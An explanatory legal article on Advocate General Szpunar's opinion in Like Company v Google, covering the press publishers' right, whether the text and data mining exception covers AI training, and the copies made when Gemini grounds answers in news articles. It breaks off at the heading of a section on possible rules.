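# Text and data mining, chatbot grounding and paywall scraping in the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

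## What was the dispute, and which rules does it turn on?

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25) is a lawsuit by a Hungarian news publisher over how Google's chatbot, Gemini, answers questions about the news. To answer, Gemini can fetch an article from a publisher's website and tell the user what it contains. The publisher argues that Google needs permission for this and should pay for it. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. The case was the first to reach that court on generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound on request). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General's opinion gives the judges independent advice on how to decide a case, but does not bind them. The judges had not ruled by late November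 2026, when Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, describes two linked complaints from press publishers. The first is that chatbot companies extract, or "scrape", articles from publishers' websites without authorisation or payment. The second is that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, which reduces the publishers' revenue and could eventually put them out of business. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), online media have already lost traffic as chatbot summaries displace search results with links, and a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees. The case concerns only one everyday use of chatbots, finding out what the web offers on a subject, and Szpunar thinks intellectual property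 law can deal with only "a small fraction" of what AI brings with it.

### The publisher and its claim

Like Company runs several Hungarian news portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton. The site's articles are free to read, and the company earns its money from the advertisements beside them. That income depends on the number of visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The publisher therefore earns nothing when someone gets the story from a chatbot and never opens the page.

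The defendant, Google Ireland Limited, belongs to the Alphabet group and offers Gemini, which it launched as Bard, to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Like Company alleges that from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024 Google continually copied its articles, made them available to the public through the chatbot and trained its language models on them, all without consent or payment. These dates come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026); the earlier summary of the referral ends the period on 7 February 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, by the time of the hearing the complaint also covered Google Search and two search features that write AI answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Szpunar's analysis is about the Gemini chatbot.

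Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, which lets publishers control how online services use their publications. This right is separate from copyright and comes from Article 15(1) of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market (the CDSM Directive). When the case was heard, the publisher made clear that its claim does not rest on copyright, as Rijo reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026).

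Copyright in a news story normally starts with the journalist, so a publisher who sues on it has to show that the journalist's rights passed to the company. Publishers gave this difficulty as one reason they needed a right of their own, according to *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that Google funded. The EU legislature created that right in 2019 with services such as news aggregators and media monitoring in mind. Chatbots like Gemini came later, and the Hungarian court was unsure, among other things, whether the legislation covers them.

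### A singer, a lake and an invented pool

The publisher gives one detailed example, a 579-word article that balatonkornyeke.hu published on 21 July 2023. It reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, had not given up on a dream of more than 20 years to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

Someone later asked Gemini for a summary, in Hungarian, of the balatonkornyeke.hu article about this plan. Bonadio and colleagues write that Like Company typed the request itself to test the system, while Rijo, working from the opinion, reports an unknown user. The request named the website and asked for a summary of that particular article, whereas an ordinary reader might have asked only about the singer's plans. One question before the Court is how much the user's part in prompting the answer should count.

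Gemini's reply described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with room for 1,000 cubic metres of water (a box of those dimensions would hold 1,875). It also mentioned some critics' fears that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. None of this was in the article.

Google attributes such passages to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up. As part of its defence, it told the Hungarian court that the answer could hardly be a copy, because it repeated only some of the facts in the article and most of the rest was invented. In the opinion, Szpunar finds no basis in the article for a whole series of the chatbot's statements, and he doubts that the example meets his test for infringement. Bonadio and colleagues describe the answer as an accurate summary of the article's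 key information, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion or with Google's pleadings.

Bonadio and colleagues conclude that Gemini's answer about the plan most plausibly came from grounding. Gemini is built on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word by training on huge quantities of text. It learns nothing in training about events after the date its training data ends. For the first version of Gemini, which they take to be the one involved, that date was February 2023, five months before the article came out.

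In grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for web pages when the user asks a question and gives the relevant passages to the language model, which bases its answer on them. Google uses grounding to make Gemini's answers more accurate and to let the chatbot answer questions about current events. The process can involve technical copies, which are copies of a page that the system holds internally and never shows the user.

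People in this case often conflated training and grounding. The Hungarian court described Gemini as neither a database nor a retrieval system, but said in the same passage that it collects data through Google Search. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive Europe of some of its benefits. It also warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which non-European multinationals rent out AI as a service, while the questions of creators' consent and pay remain unsolved.

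### Four questions from a Hungarian court

Like Company sued in the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, a regional court for the area around the capital. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can pause its case and ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides who wins. Other national courts facing a similar question must also follow the ruling.

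Like Company asked for the referral. It argued that both sides needed to know how the Court of Justice interprets the law before they fixed their positions, because Hungarian procedure would not let them do so later. The Hungarian court agreed to refer the case on 10 March 2025 and lodged four questions with the Court on 3 April 2025. Two concern the training of language models, and two concern the answers users see.

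| Question | Subject | What the Hungarian court asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers | Does it count as communication to the public when a chatbot's answer shows text partly identical to a publisher's web page, and long enough for the press publishers' right to protect it? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word? |
| 2 | Training | Does training a language model on text, so that it learns linguistic patterns, count as reproducing that text? |
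| 3 | Training | If so, does the EU exception for text and data mining permit that copying where the works are lawfully accessible? |
| 4 | Answers | If a user's instruction matches or refers to a press article, and the answer shows all or part of that article, is the chatbot provider reproducing it? |

The first question presupposes that the chatbot's answer contained a protected amount of the publisher's text, which Google disputes. The second and third presuppose that training on Like Company's articles is relevant to the case, which is doubtful if the only article in evidence was published after the training data ended.

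The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber of 15 judges, which it reserves for important cases. According to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*, the publisher's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges that the dolphin story was only one example, and that the real subject was Google's continuous use of the publisher's work without consent or compensation. Google's lawyers replied that a chatbot constructs new text from probabilities and that nothing in the Hungarian file showed Gemini reproducing a specific article. Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei, who is preparing the case, asked whether Google accepted that a language model might memorise text. Albrecht Conrad, for Google, conceded that nobody could rule it out statistically. The European Commission urged the judges to consider how companies train models separately from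 what the models produce.

The judges also wanted to know whether EU copyright rules apply to training done outside Europe, as Preiss reported in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (2026). Google had argued from the start that it did not train the chatbot in Hungary, so Hungarian law could not apply to the training. Like Company answered that this would let companies avoid European rules by moving their servers.

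At least in its structure, Szpunar's opinion separates training from the chatbot's answers. It deals with training in one part, under the label "hypothetical", and with the answers in another, under the label "relevant". His earlier questions had alarmed Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex who co-wrote the article that Google funded. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes Szpunar suggesting that a court might have to look at the whole chain of actions, from training to answer, to find out where the harm occurred. Google's lawyer objected that copying a work and showing it to the public are different acts under different rights. Guadamuz agreed with Google and added that Szpunar had used the words training, grounding and RAG interchangeably.

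The Court had scheduled the opinion for 3 September 2026, but Szpunar delivered it two months later. It has about 240 numbered points. Szpunar more or less apologises for the length, explaining that he wanted to help the Court with the hypothetical matters as well. On some of these he gives only a provisional view and reserves the right to refine it in future cases.

An Advocate General sits at the Court alongside the judges but does not vote on the judgment. Acting with complete independence, the Advocate General proposes a legal solution to the case before the judges begin their deliberations. The judges may reach a different result, or the same result for different reasons. Szpunar's views on press publishers carry some weight with them. In May 2026 the Grand Chamber largely followed his earlier opinion on the same right, in a dispute between Meta and the Italian authorities over compensation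 for publishers.

### The rights that the publisher can invoke

The case depends on two EU directives, laws that each member state has to write into its own legislation. The Hungarian court considers the Hungarian provisions essentially identical to the EU rules, so the meaning of the directives should settle the legal questions.

The older one is Directive 2001/29/EC, the InfoSoc Directive, which sets out the main EU copyright rights and exceptions for the internet. Article 2 covers the reproduction right, which is the exclusive right to allow or forbid copying. It applies to "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copies, in any form and by any means, of all or part of a work. Even a copy that exists for a moment in a computer's memory can therefore count. Article 3(2) covers the making available right, which is the exclusive right to let members of the public reach protected material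 "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". The standard example is putting a film on a streaming site. The Hungarian court's first question used the broader expression "communication to the public" but cited Article 3(2).

Neither article mentions press publishers, but Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive gives publishers established in a member state both rights for "the online use of their press publications by information society service providers", meaning commercial online services. Under Article 2(4), a press publication is a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing. It must be an item in a newspaper, magazine or other regularly updated publication under a single title, aim to inform the general public, and appear under the editorial responsibility and control of a service provider.

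This construction matters for Like Company because a publisher that claims no copyright has the two InfoSoc rights only through Article 15(1), subject to the limits in Article 15. The Hungarian court wondered whether the general right in Article 3(2) might exclude the application of Article 15. Bonadio and colleagues fear that a publisher able to sue on Article 3(2) alone would escape those limits.

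Article 15(1) does not apply to hyperlinks, individual words, "very short extracts" or private, non-commercial uses by individual readers. A search engine may therefore link to an article without a licence. The directive's preamble makes clear that mere facts are not protected either, so if a newspaper reveals that a singer wants dolphins in a lake, anyone may repeat that fact. The right protects only the article's form of expression, meaning the particular way it presents its content.

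The directive does not specify how many words a very short extract may contain. Like Company contends that a service may use the title at most. It also argues that the permitted length must not increase with the length of the article, because publishers of long articles would then lose a great deal. Google maintains that Gemini's answer is below the limit, whatever the exact limit is.

On the making available right, Google also points out that every internet user could already open balatonkornyeke.hu, which matters because the Court's case law often asks whether a use reaches a "new public". Szpunar addressed a related question on 19 November 2026, in his opinion on Belgium's rules for paying publishers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that the press publishers' right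 does not apply when publishers themselves place their publications on an online service, but that the service's reuse of a publication the publisher has already put online is a separate act covered by the exclusive right. On that reading, the free availability of an article does not by itself put it outside the right.

### The exception for text and data mining

Google also pleads two exceptions in case the Court finds that it did copy. One is the temporary copy exception in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which allows certain transient copies that form part of a technical process. The other, the subject of the third question, is the text and data mining (TDM) exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive.

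Article 2(2) of that directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. A program that counts how often newspapers mention inflation clearly fits this definition, but it is much less clear from the wording alone whether a system that learns how to write from newspapers also fits.

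For mining in this sense, Article 4 permits copying without the rightholder's consent, and it expressly covers the press publishers' right as well as the reproduction right in the InfoSoc Directive. It does so on conditions:

- The person who copies must have lawful access to the material, either because the rightholder allows it or because the material is openly available, without getting around a restriction.
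- That person may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.
- The rightholder must not have opted out. Such an opt-out, or rights reservation, has to be express and appropriate in form, which for content published online means that a machine must be able to read it.

Article 4 is an exception for copying only. It does not protect a company that makes an article available to the public, so even a broad reading of it would not settle the first question.

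### What Szpunar proposes

Szpunar advises the Court to reject the two training questions as hypothetical, and adds that the text and data mining exception permits training as a general rule. He proposes that a provider can infringe the reproduction right through its chatbot's answers in two situations. The first is where the chatbot has accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical measure, such as a working paywall. The second is where the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original. If answers do this systematically, the provider as a rule also infringes the making available right. The provider is liable where such uses are inherent in its business model, or where it has failed to take credible and effective steps against them.

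## Does the text and data mining exception cover the training of AI models?

Szpunar thinks the exception generally covers training, provided the conditions on lawful access and opt-outs are met, but he would prefer the Court to leave the question for another case.

### Why the training questions are hypothetical

The Court of Justice normally presumes that a national court's questions are relevant. However, it rejects hypothetical questions as inadmissible, because its task is to help decide real disputes and not to give advisory opinions on general points of law.

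One of Szpunar's two reasons for putting the second and third questions in this category is a lack of evidence. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he sees no proof that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. The dolphin article cannot supply that proof if it was published after the model's training data ended. Some commentators had doubted from the start that training was relevant. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a blog post on the referral, argued that the chatbot had only opened the website and summarised what it found there.

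The other reason is legal. Article 15(1) gives publishers control only over the "online use" of their publications, and Szpunar regards grounding as an online use but not training. Because Like Company claims no copyright, it can rely only on Article 15(1). If Szpunar is right, its complaint about training would fail even with better evidence, and no other press publisher could use Article 15(1) against training either. A publisher that had acquired its journalists' copyright could instead invoke the ordinary reproduction right in Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, which is not limited to online uses.

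This second reason has to be reconciled with the wording of Article 4, which lists the press publishers' right among the rights that the text and data mining exception overrides. The legislature would probably not have included it if mining could never be an online use of a press publication. Perhaps it had in mind mining that directly supports an online service. For example, a media monitoring company may copy today's articles to tell clients which ones mention their products. Training a language model, by contrast, happens before there is any service for the public to use.

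Szpunar nevertheless answers both questions, in part provisionally, so the judges can use his analysis if they disagree with him on admissibility.

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes neither funding nor instructions from interested parties, had also asked the Court to be careful. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* accepts that the publisher has a plausible complaint about a chatbot that reproduces its articles. But the Society calls the referral "factually murky" and warns that the Court could end up defining the limits of permitted training for every kind of work. It objects to settling such a large question on such a poor record, and takes no side there between publishers and AI companies.

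### Does EU law reach training outside Europe?

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying done there. A company that downloads European newspapers in California and trains its model there may therefore argue that EU law does not apply. Szpunar addresses this question before he examines the copies, because if EU law does not apply to the training, there is no infringement under EU law and no need for an exception.

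The Advocate General concludes that Article 15(1) can govern the chatbot's answers consistently with the principle of territoriality. Training is harder to connect to Europe because the downloading and computation can both happen on foreign servers, and nothing need reach a European user until the company releases a product months later.

When conduct crosses borders, courts often look for "targeting", meaning signs that someone abroad aimed an activity at the public in a particular country. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, lists EU trade marks, the database right and the distribution right as areas where this approach has prevailed. It also cites *Grand Production* (C-423/21), a case about television programmes retransmitted online, in which Szpunar indicated that a member state's copyright law might apply even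 without targeting. The Court never ruled on this, because the national court withdrew its questions. That case was about showing programmes to viewers, and applying EU law to copies made abroad that no European ever sees would go further.

The EU legislature has dealt with foreign training in another way, through the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. According to the Act's preamble, this duty should apply wherever the training took place. Regulators can therefore enforce it against a company that trained its model in California, but that does not necessarily mean an author can sue the company in Europe for the copies it made there.

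An author might have another basis for a claim if the finished model itself contained a copy of the work. A company that installed such a model on a server in Frankfurt would be copying the work in Germany, regardless of where the training took place.

### The copies made before and during training

To train a language model, a developer first collects text, much of it from the web. The developer removes menus, advertisements and duplicates, and stores the rest as a dataset. Software then divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.

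During training, the computer loads a stretch of this text into memory, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A program compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The process repeats across the whole dataset until the predictions are good enough.

Szpunar concludes that using protected works to train AI models involves acts of reproduction, and he considers the stages before training as well as training itself. A dataset file that contains the text of an article is clearly a copy of that article, even if nobody reads it. The text a computer loads into memory during training may last only a moment, but temporary copies also count as reproductions.

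The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, likewise finds copying in the original scraping, in the creation, publication and downloading of datasets, in the training, and in the use of the resulting model. In the Assembly's view, each copy of a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional and European law, similarly describes how the developer copies the content into a dataset, formats it and then processes it for training and testing.

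Bonadio and colleagues dispute that training "as such" is reproduction. They argue that it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the author's expression in the model. They add that more empirical evidence about the technical steps would be useful. Their argument is reasonable for the weights, but it hardly applies to the dataset, because a developer who wants only the patterns still has to copy the text to find them. Perhaps for this reason, they also argue as a fallback that if training does involve temporary copies, Article 4 permits them where no valid opt-out exists.

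### Is there a copy inside the trained model?

After training, the developer can delete the dataset and keep the weights, which contain no sentences that a person could read. Yet some models can reproduce long passages from their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

Szpunar considers the trained model separately from the copies made to train it. The distinction matters because Article 4 lets a miner keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer can delete a dataset when training ends, but a copy in the weights would last as long as the model, and the developer might have to retrain or withdraw the model to remove it.

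The same problem arises in the United States, where more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's weights record statistical relationships rather than storing text as a database does. The model usually generates text partly by chance, so the same request may produce a protected passage one time and something else the next. Courts have never had to decide whether information that might or might not yield a work is a copy of that work.

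Lemley, a law professor who has represented defendants in some of these lawsuits, and Cooper, a computer scientist, expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model would contain a copy of a work only if someone could extract that work from it in a straightforward way. The same model might then contain a copy of a famous novel but not of a local news story. This would make it hard for a company to know whether its model was lawful, since the answer could differ for each of the millions of works in the training data. Lemley and Cooper find the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

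That prediction concerns American law, and the EU reproduction right has its own broad wording. In any case, a functional test would probably not help Like Company much. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as song lyrics and well-known books, and they are less likely to memorise a short article on a regional news site.

### Does Article 4 cover those copies?

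Szpunar interprets Article 4 by its wording, context and purpose, which is the Court's usual method, and concludes that it generally permits the copying needed for training. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EuGH-Gutachten*, an article for a German news site on AI, that the condition of lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites.

The best argument for this interpretation is the wording of the definition of mining. Training fits it fairly easily, since a program analyses text automatically and records in the weights which words tend to follow which others. The definition does not specify what the miner may do with the results.

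The context also supports applying the exception to AI training. The CDSM Directive has two mining exceptions. Article 3 is limited to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, but Article 4 is open to anyone, including commercial companies. The directive's preamble lists "the development of new applications or technologies" among the purposes for which businesses and public bodies use mining, and that includes language models, at least on an ordinary reading.

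Those who think the exception doesn't cover training argue that the legislature allowed free copying for analysis and never considered a machine that writes newspaper articles. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The usual examples of mining at the time were things like searching thousands of medical papers for links between a drug and a side effect, where the researcher wants the facts and has no use for the prose. A developer training a chatbot also wants the prose, because the model has to learn how people write, and the model's output may then compete with the texts it learned from.

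PACE makes part of this argument when it says that the exceptions predate generative AI and leave it to copyright holders to opt out. It does not think current EU law offers a solution. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic analysis of the Hungarian referral, adds that AI output may substitute for the original work in function. Substitution is not a formal test of infringement, but the analysis treats it as relevant to whether an exception should apply. Opponents can also rely on the Court's general rule that exceptions to copyright must be interpreted strictly.

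Against this, legislation often applies to technology that its drafters did not foresee. Under the definition, the information that mining produces "includes but is not limited to" certain examples, which suggests that the drafters expected mining to develop. Analysis would also be difficult to separate from generation in practice, because the same trained model may sort complaints, translate contracts and write poems. If the exception depended on the eventual use, a developer could not know at the time of copying whether the copying was lawful.

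Opponents' one argument from the wording is that the technique must aim to "generate information", whereas a developer who trains a chatbot arguably aims to generate a machine that writes. Supporters would answer that the weights record patterns and correlations, so producing them generates information. On the whole, the wording favours Szpunar's broad interpretation, though it does not rule out the narrower one.

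Legislation since 2019 also suggests that Article 4 covers AI training. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would be odd if the article did not apply to training. Italy went further in September 2025 by passing a law on mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI". Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, reads the Italian provision as clarifying that AI training must comply with the existing exceptions, not as creating a new one. These laws are evidence of how legislators understand Article 4, but a national parliament cannot settle what an EU directive means, and a duty to respect opt-outs does not prove that all other training is lawful.

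The IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) argues that both the exceptions themselves and the three-step test limit what developers can do without a licence. Szpunar's conclusion need not conflict with that, since he says only that training is permitted as a general rule. A developer who ignored an opt-out, for instance, would still infringe.

### The three-step test

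A use that fits the wording of an exception must also pass the three-step test, which EU law takes from international copyright treaties. The exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The CDSM Directive applies this test to Article 4. Szpunar considers each requirement and concludes that none requires a narrower interpretation of Article 4.

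The scale of AI training makes it harder to show that the exception is limited to special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel said that such an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in its scope and reach. It rejected an American exemption for businesses that played broadcast music, partly because the exemption covered most bars and restaurants in the country. An exception that lets any company copy much of the public web does not look narrow by comparison. Szpunar nonetheless accepts that training is a special case. Article 4 gives his view some support, because it covers copying for one defined purpose and restricts it further through conditions on access and opt-outs. On this view, the number of works copied matters less than the purpose of the copies.

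**Normal exploitation.** A use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners ordinarily earn money from their works. News companies have begun to sell AI developers permission to train on their archives. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that Szpunar states at point 122 that a market for training licences already exists. This looks like a strong argument for publishers, who can say that free training takes away something they already sell.

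The argument is partly circular. Companies buy licences when they need permission, or fear that they might. If Article 4 gives them permission, they have less reason to buy, and licences sold while the law was unclear cannot show what it requires. In the United States, two lower courts have held that training can be fair use, the general American exception to copyright. In one of those cases, *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the claim for lost training fees as circular. But he also warned that a model which flooded the market with competing works could do the kind of harm that copyright law recognises.

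At point 130, Szpunar says that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Someone who reads a hundred crime novels and writes a rival one may take readers from their authors without infringing their rights. The same may be true of a company whose model learns from newspapers and then writes original text. If the model's answer reproduces a particular article, the publisher can sue over the answer. This reasoning only partly addresses Chhabria's concern about volume, because a model can produce thousands of crime novels in the time a person takes to write one.

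The third requirement allows some harm to rightholders, as long as it does not amount to unreasonable prejudice. Szpunar acknowledges at point 135 that training without payment would reduce licensing revenue. At point 137 he says that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, meaning the cost of finding each owner, negotiating a price and checking that both sides keep to the deal. A model may learn from millions of websites, and for most of them negotiating would cost more than the licence was worth.

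High transaction costs are a good reason not to require a separate contract for every web page, but they do not by themselves show that training should be free. Radio stations solve a similar problem with music by paying collecting societies, which license the works of many songwriters at once. Szpunar says at point 151 that a tariff, or standard price, may be preferable to bilateral licences where transaction costs are high. These costs also vary a great deal between publishers. Some large newspaper groups have negotiated with AI companies, but the owner of a small regional site probably cannot. The opt-out reduces the prejudice to publishers who use it, because they can still sell licences for the rights they have reserved.

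Schrepel, a competition law scholar, objects to how the opinion supports its claims about the market. He and a second reader read it separately and found 34 numbered points that make such claims, including points 122, 135 and 137. Eighteen of the 34 cite no source. The others cite material such as legal scholarship, American rulings, studies and press reports. None cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel grants that a premise is not wrong just because it has no source, and he regards several of the premises, including the one about competition, as standard. But how much harm is reasonable depends partly on how much money publishers would lose, and Schrepel found no measurement of prices in the opinion.

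### What two German cases add

German courts have already applied the exception, in one case to the preparation of a dataset and in another to a finished model.

In *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that had built a public dataset of almost six billion links to images, each with a description. Developers use such datasets to train image generators. To build the dataset, LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website and used software to check whether the image matched the description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs.

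The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It treated the comparison of pictures with descriptions as mining and relied on the exception for scientific research. It also commented on Article 4, citing the AI Act as evidence that the legislature thought the article covered the creation of training datasets. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. According to *Text and data mining for AI training*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman, Kneschke failed to show that the agency's prohibition had met the standard for a machine-readable opt-out in 2021. The appeal judges expressly limited their reasoning to steps taken before training and left open whether the exception covers the training of generative models.

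*GEMA v OpenAI* addressed the question the Hamburg judges had left open. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to produce.

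On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They held that this memorisation was reproduction, even though the models stored the lyrics only as numerical values. It was enough that someone could make the text perceptible again by technical means.

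The Munich judges accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a language model's developer makes to assemble a dataset, because analysis requires those copies and does not in itself damage the author's ability to sell the work. But the exception does not cover the copy that remains in a model that has memorised a whole song, because memorising the song goes beyond extracting information from it.

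The two cases are therefore easier to reconcile than their results suggest. The Hamburg court allowed copying to prepare for training, while the Munich court objected to what remained in the model afterwards. Szpunar's general rule could accommodate both if memorisation is an exception to it. The Munich approach would still be a serious problem for AI companies, because developers cannot easily predict which texts a model will memorise.

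The Munich decision was a first-instance judgment and open to appeal, and the Hamburg appeal court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If the EU Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar and declines to answer the Hungarian court's questions on training, a German court could refer similar questions in a case with much better evidence of copying.

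## Are the copies made during grounding free?

Some of the copies are free, according to the opinion. Szpunar finds that grounding may involve technical copies of press articles, and that these are "legally relevant or freely permitted" depending on the circumstances. A provider needs the publisher's permission only for the legally relevant copies. Unlawful access, for example, makes a copy legally relevant. It is less clear which legal rule permits the other copies, and that rule determines how long Google may keep a page and whether a publisher can opt out.

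### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks Gemini what the singer Kozsó plans to do at Lake Balaton. The system first determines whether the question needs a web search. If it does, the language model writes one or more search queries, and Google's search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software obtains the text of the most promising pages, selects the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from. The model then produces an answer one token at a time, and the system usually adds links.

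Grounding doesn't change the model's weights. Once Gemini has answered, the model retains nothing about Kozsó, and the system has to search again when the next person asks. But the article's text passes through several parts of the system, and each may hold a copy. The durations below are typical of such systems, not measurements of Gemini.

| Stage | Copy that may arise | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
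| Crawling, before anyone asks | The text of the page in the search index | Days or months, until Google revisits or drops the page |
| Retrieval | The page in a server's memory, taken from the index or fetched live | Seconds, unless the system caches it for later requests |
| Selection | Passages cut from the page | Seconds |
| Prompt | The same passages next to the user's question, first as text and then as tokens | Until the answer is complete, or longer if the user asks follow-up questions |

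Google's documentation suggests that the text usually comes from the index. Its guidance for website owners describes grounding as supplying the model with "content from the Google Search index" at the time of the prompt. Google also offers developers a tool that points Gemini at a particular web address. According to its documentation, the tool first looks for the page in an internal cache and fetches it live only if it isn't there. Both descriptions date from 2025, and the chatbot of 2023 may have worked differently.

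The Hungarian court's referral gives a similar account. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the court reports Google's explanation that the chatbot "uses the Google Search database" to collect data. Google added that the chatbot could display a modified version of an article if the user had already supplied the original. The blog post refers to both the website's "live content" and the search index, but a live fetch creates a new copy when the user asks, whereas an index lookup relies on a copy that Google made earlier.

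According to the law firm William Fry, Google also argued that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles. This may be true of the language model alone, which has no stored articles to consult, but it is hard to reconcile with a search system that gives the model an article's text. In any case, Szpunar presumes that the chatbot used Like Company's articles to answer users' questions.

He also notes, at point 227, that Google uses the same bots to index websites for search and to scrape them for the chatbot, as Schrepel reports. A single visit may therefore produce a copy that serves both purposes, and a court would find it difficult to say that such a copy exists only for grounding or only for search.

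### Why grounding is an online use

Like Company's right covers only an "online use" of its articles. Szpunar considers grounding such a use, but not training. In its press release on the opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes grounding as collecting information from the web in real time.

The directive's preamble helps to explain the distinction, because it describes news aggregators and media monitoring services as businesses that depend on reusing press publications and earn money from doing so. A grounded chatbot is much like them because it finds today's articles and tells a user what they contain. Guadamuz, who is generally sympathetic to Google's position, calls grounding "pretty much an online search for updated information".

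Grounding uses a particular article to answer a particular question while the user waits. Training also serves an online chatbot in the end, but it uses each article to make tiny adjustments to weights that affect every answer the model gives. It would be odd to call an answer about cooking or tax an online use of a story about dolphins just because the model was trained on that story.

The search index is harder to classify, because Google copies a page into it before anyone has asked about the page, and perhaps nobody ever will. If an online use has to happen in real time, the copy in the index looks more like a training copy until the chatbot uses it. A court could avoid this difficulty by treating indexing as part of running an online search service, which is itself an online use. It would then have to explain why collecting pages for a search engine is an online use and collecting them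 for a training dataset is not.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* criticised the referral as unclear about "online use" and observed that retrieval is generally not part of a model's learning process. Szpunar answers the second criticism by dealing with training and grounding separately. The first is harder to answer because the Hungarian court did not establish where Gemini got the text.

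The analysis also depends on whether EU law applies to grounding. Szpunar thinks that it can, and the facts offer considerable support for his view. An Irish company offers the chatbot to users in Europe, the publisher is Hungarian, and the user wanted an answer in Hungarian.

*Football Dataco v Sportradar* (C-173/11) is also a useful precedent. In that case, a company stored football data on servers in Germany and Austria and sent it to users in Britain. The Court ruled in 2012 that the sending took place at least in the country where the users were, if the company intended to target them.

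That reasoning covers the answer on the user's screen more easily than the technical copies behind it. Google may hold those copies on a server in the United States, and no European sees them. If a court has to locate every act separately, EU law might govern the answer but not the copies used to produce it, and a publisher would have to find out which data centre handled each question. Szpunar deals with territoriality before he separates the technical copies from the answer, which suggests that he treats the use as a whole when deciding where it takes place.

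Finally, Szpunar finds that the use in this case is "not manifestly free" under the limits built into Article 15(1), such as the one for very short extracts. Bonadio and colleagues argue that grounded summaries fall outside the right if they paraphrase an article within that limit. But their argument concerns only the text shown to the user. A system that loads the whole 579-word article into memory has copied all of it, even if the answer repeats only six words, so Google needs another rule to cover the technical copies.

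### Three possible rules

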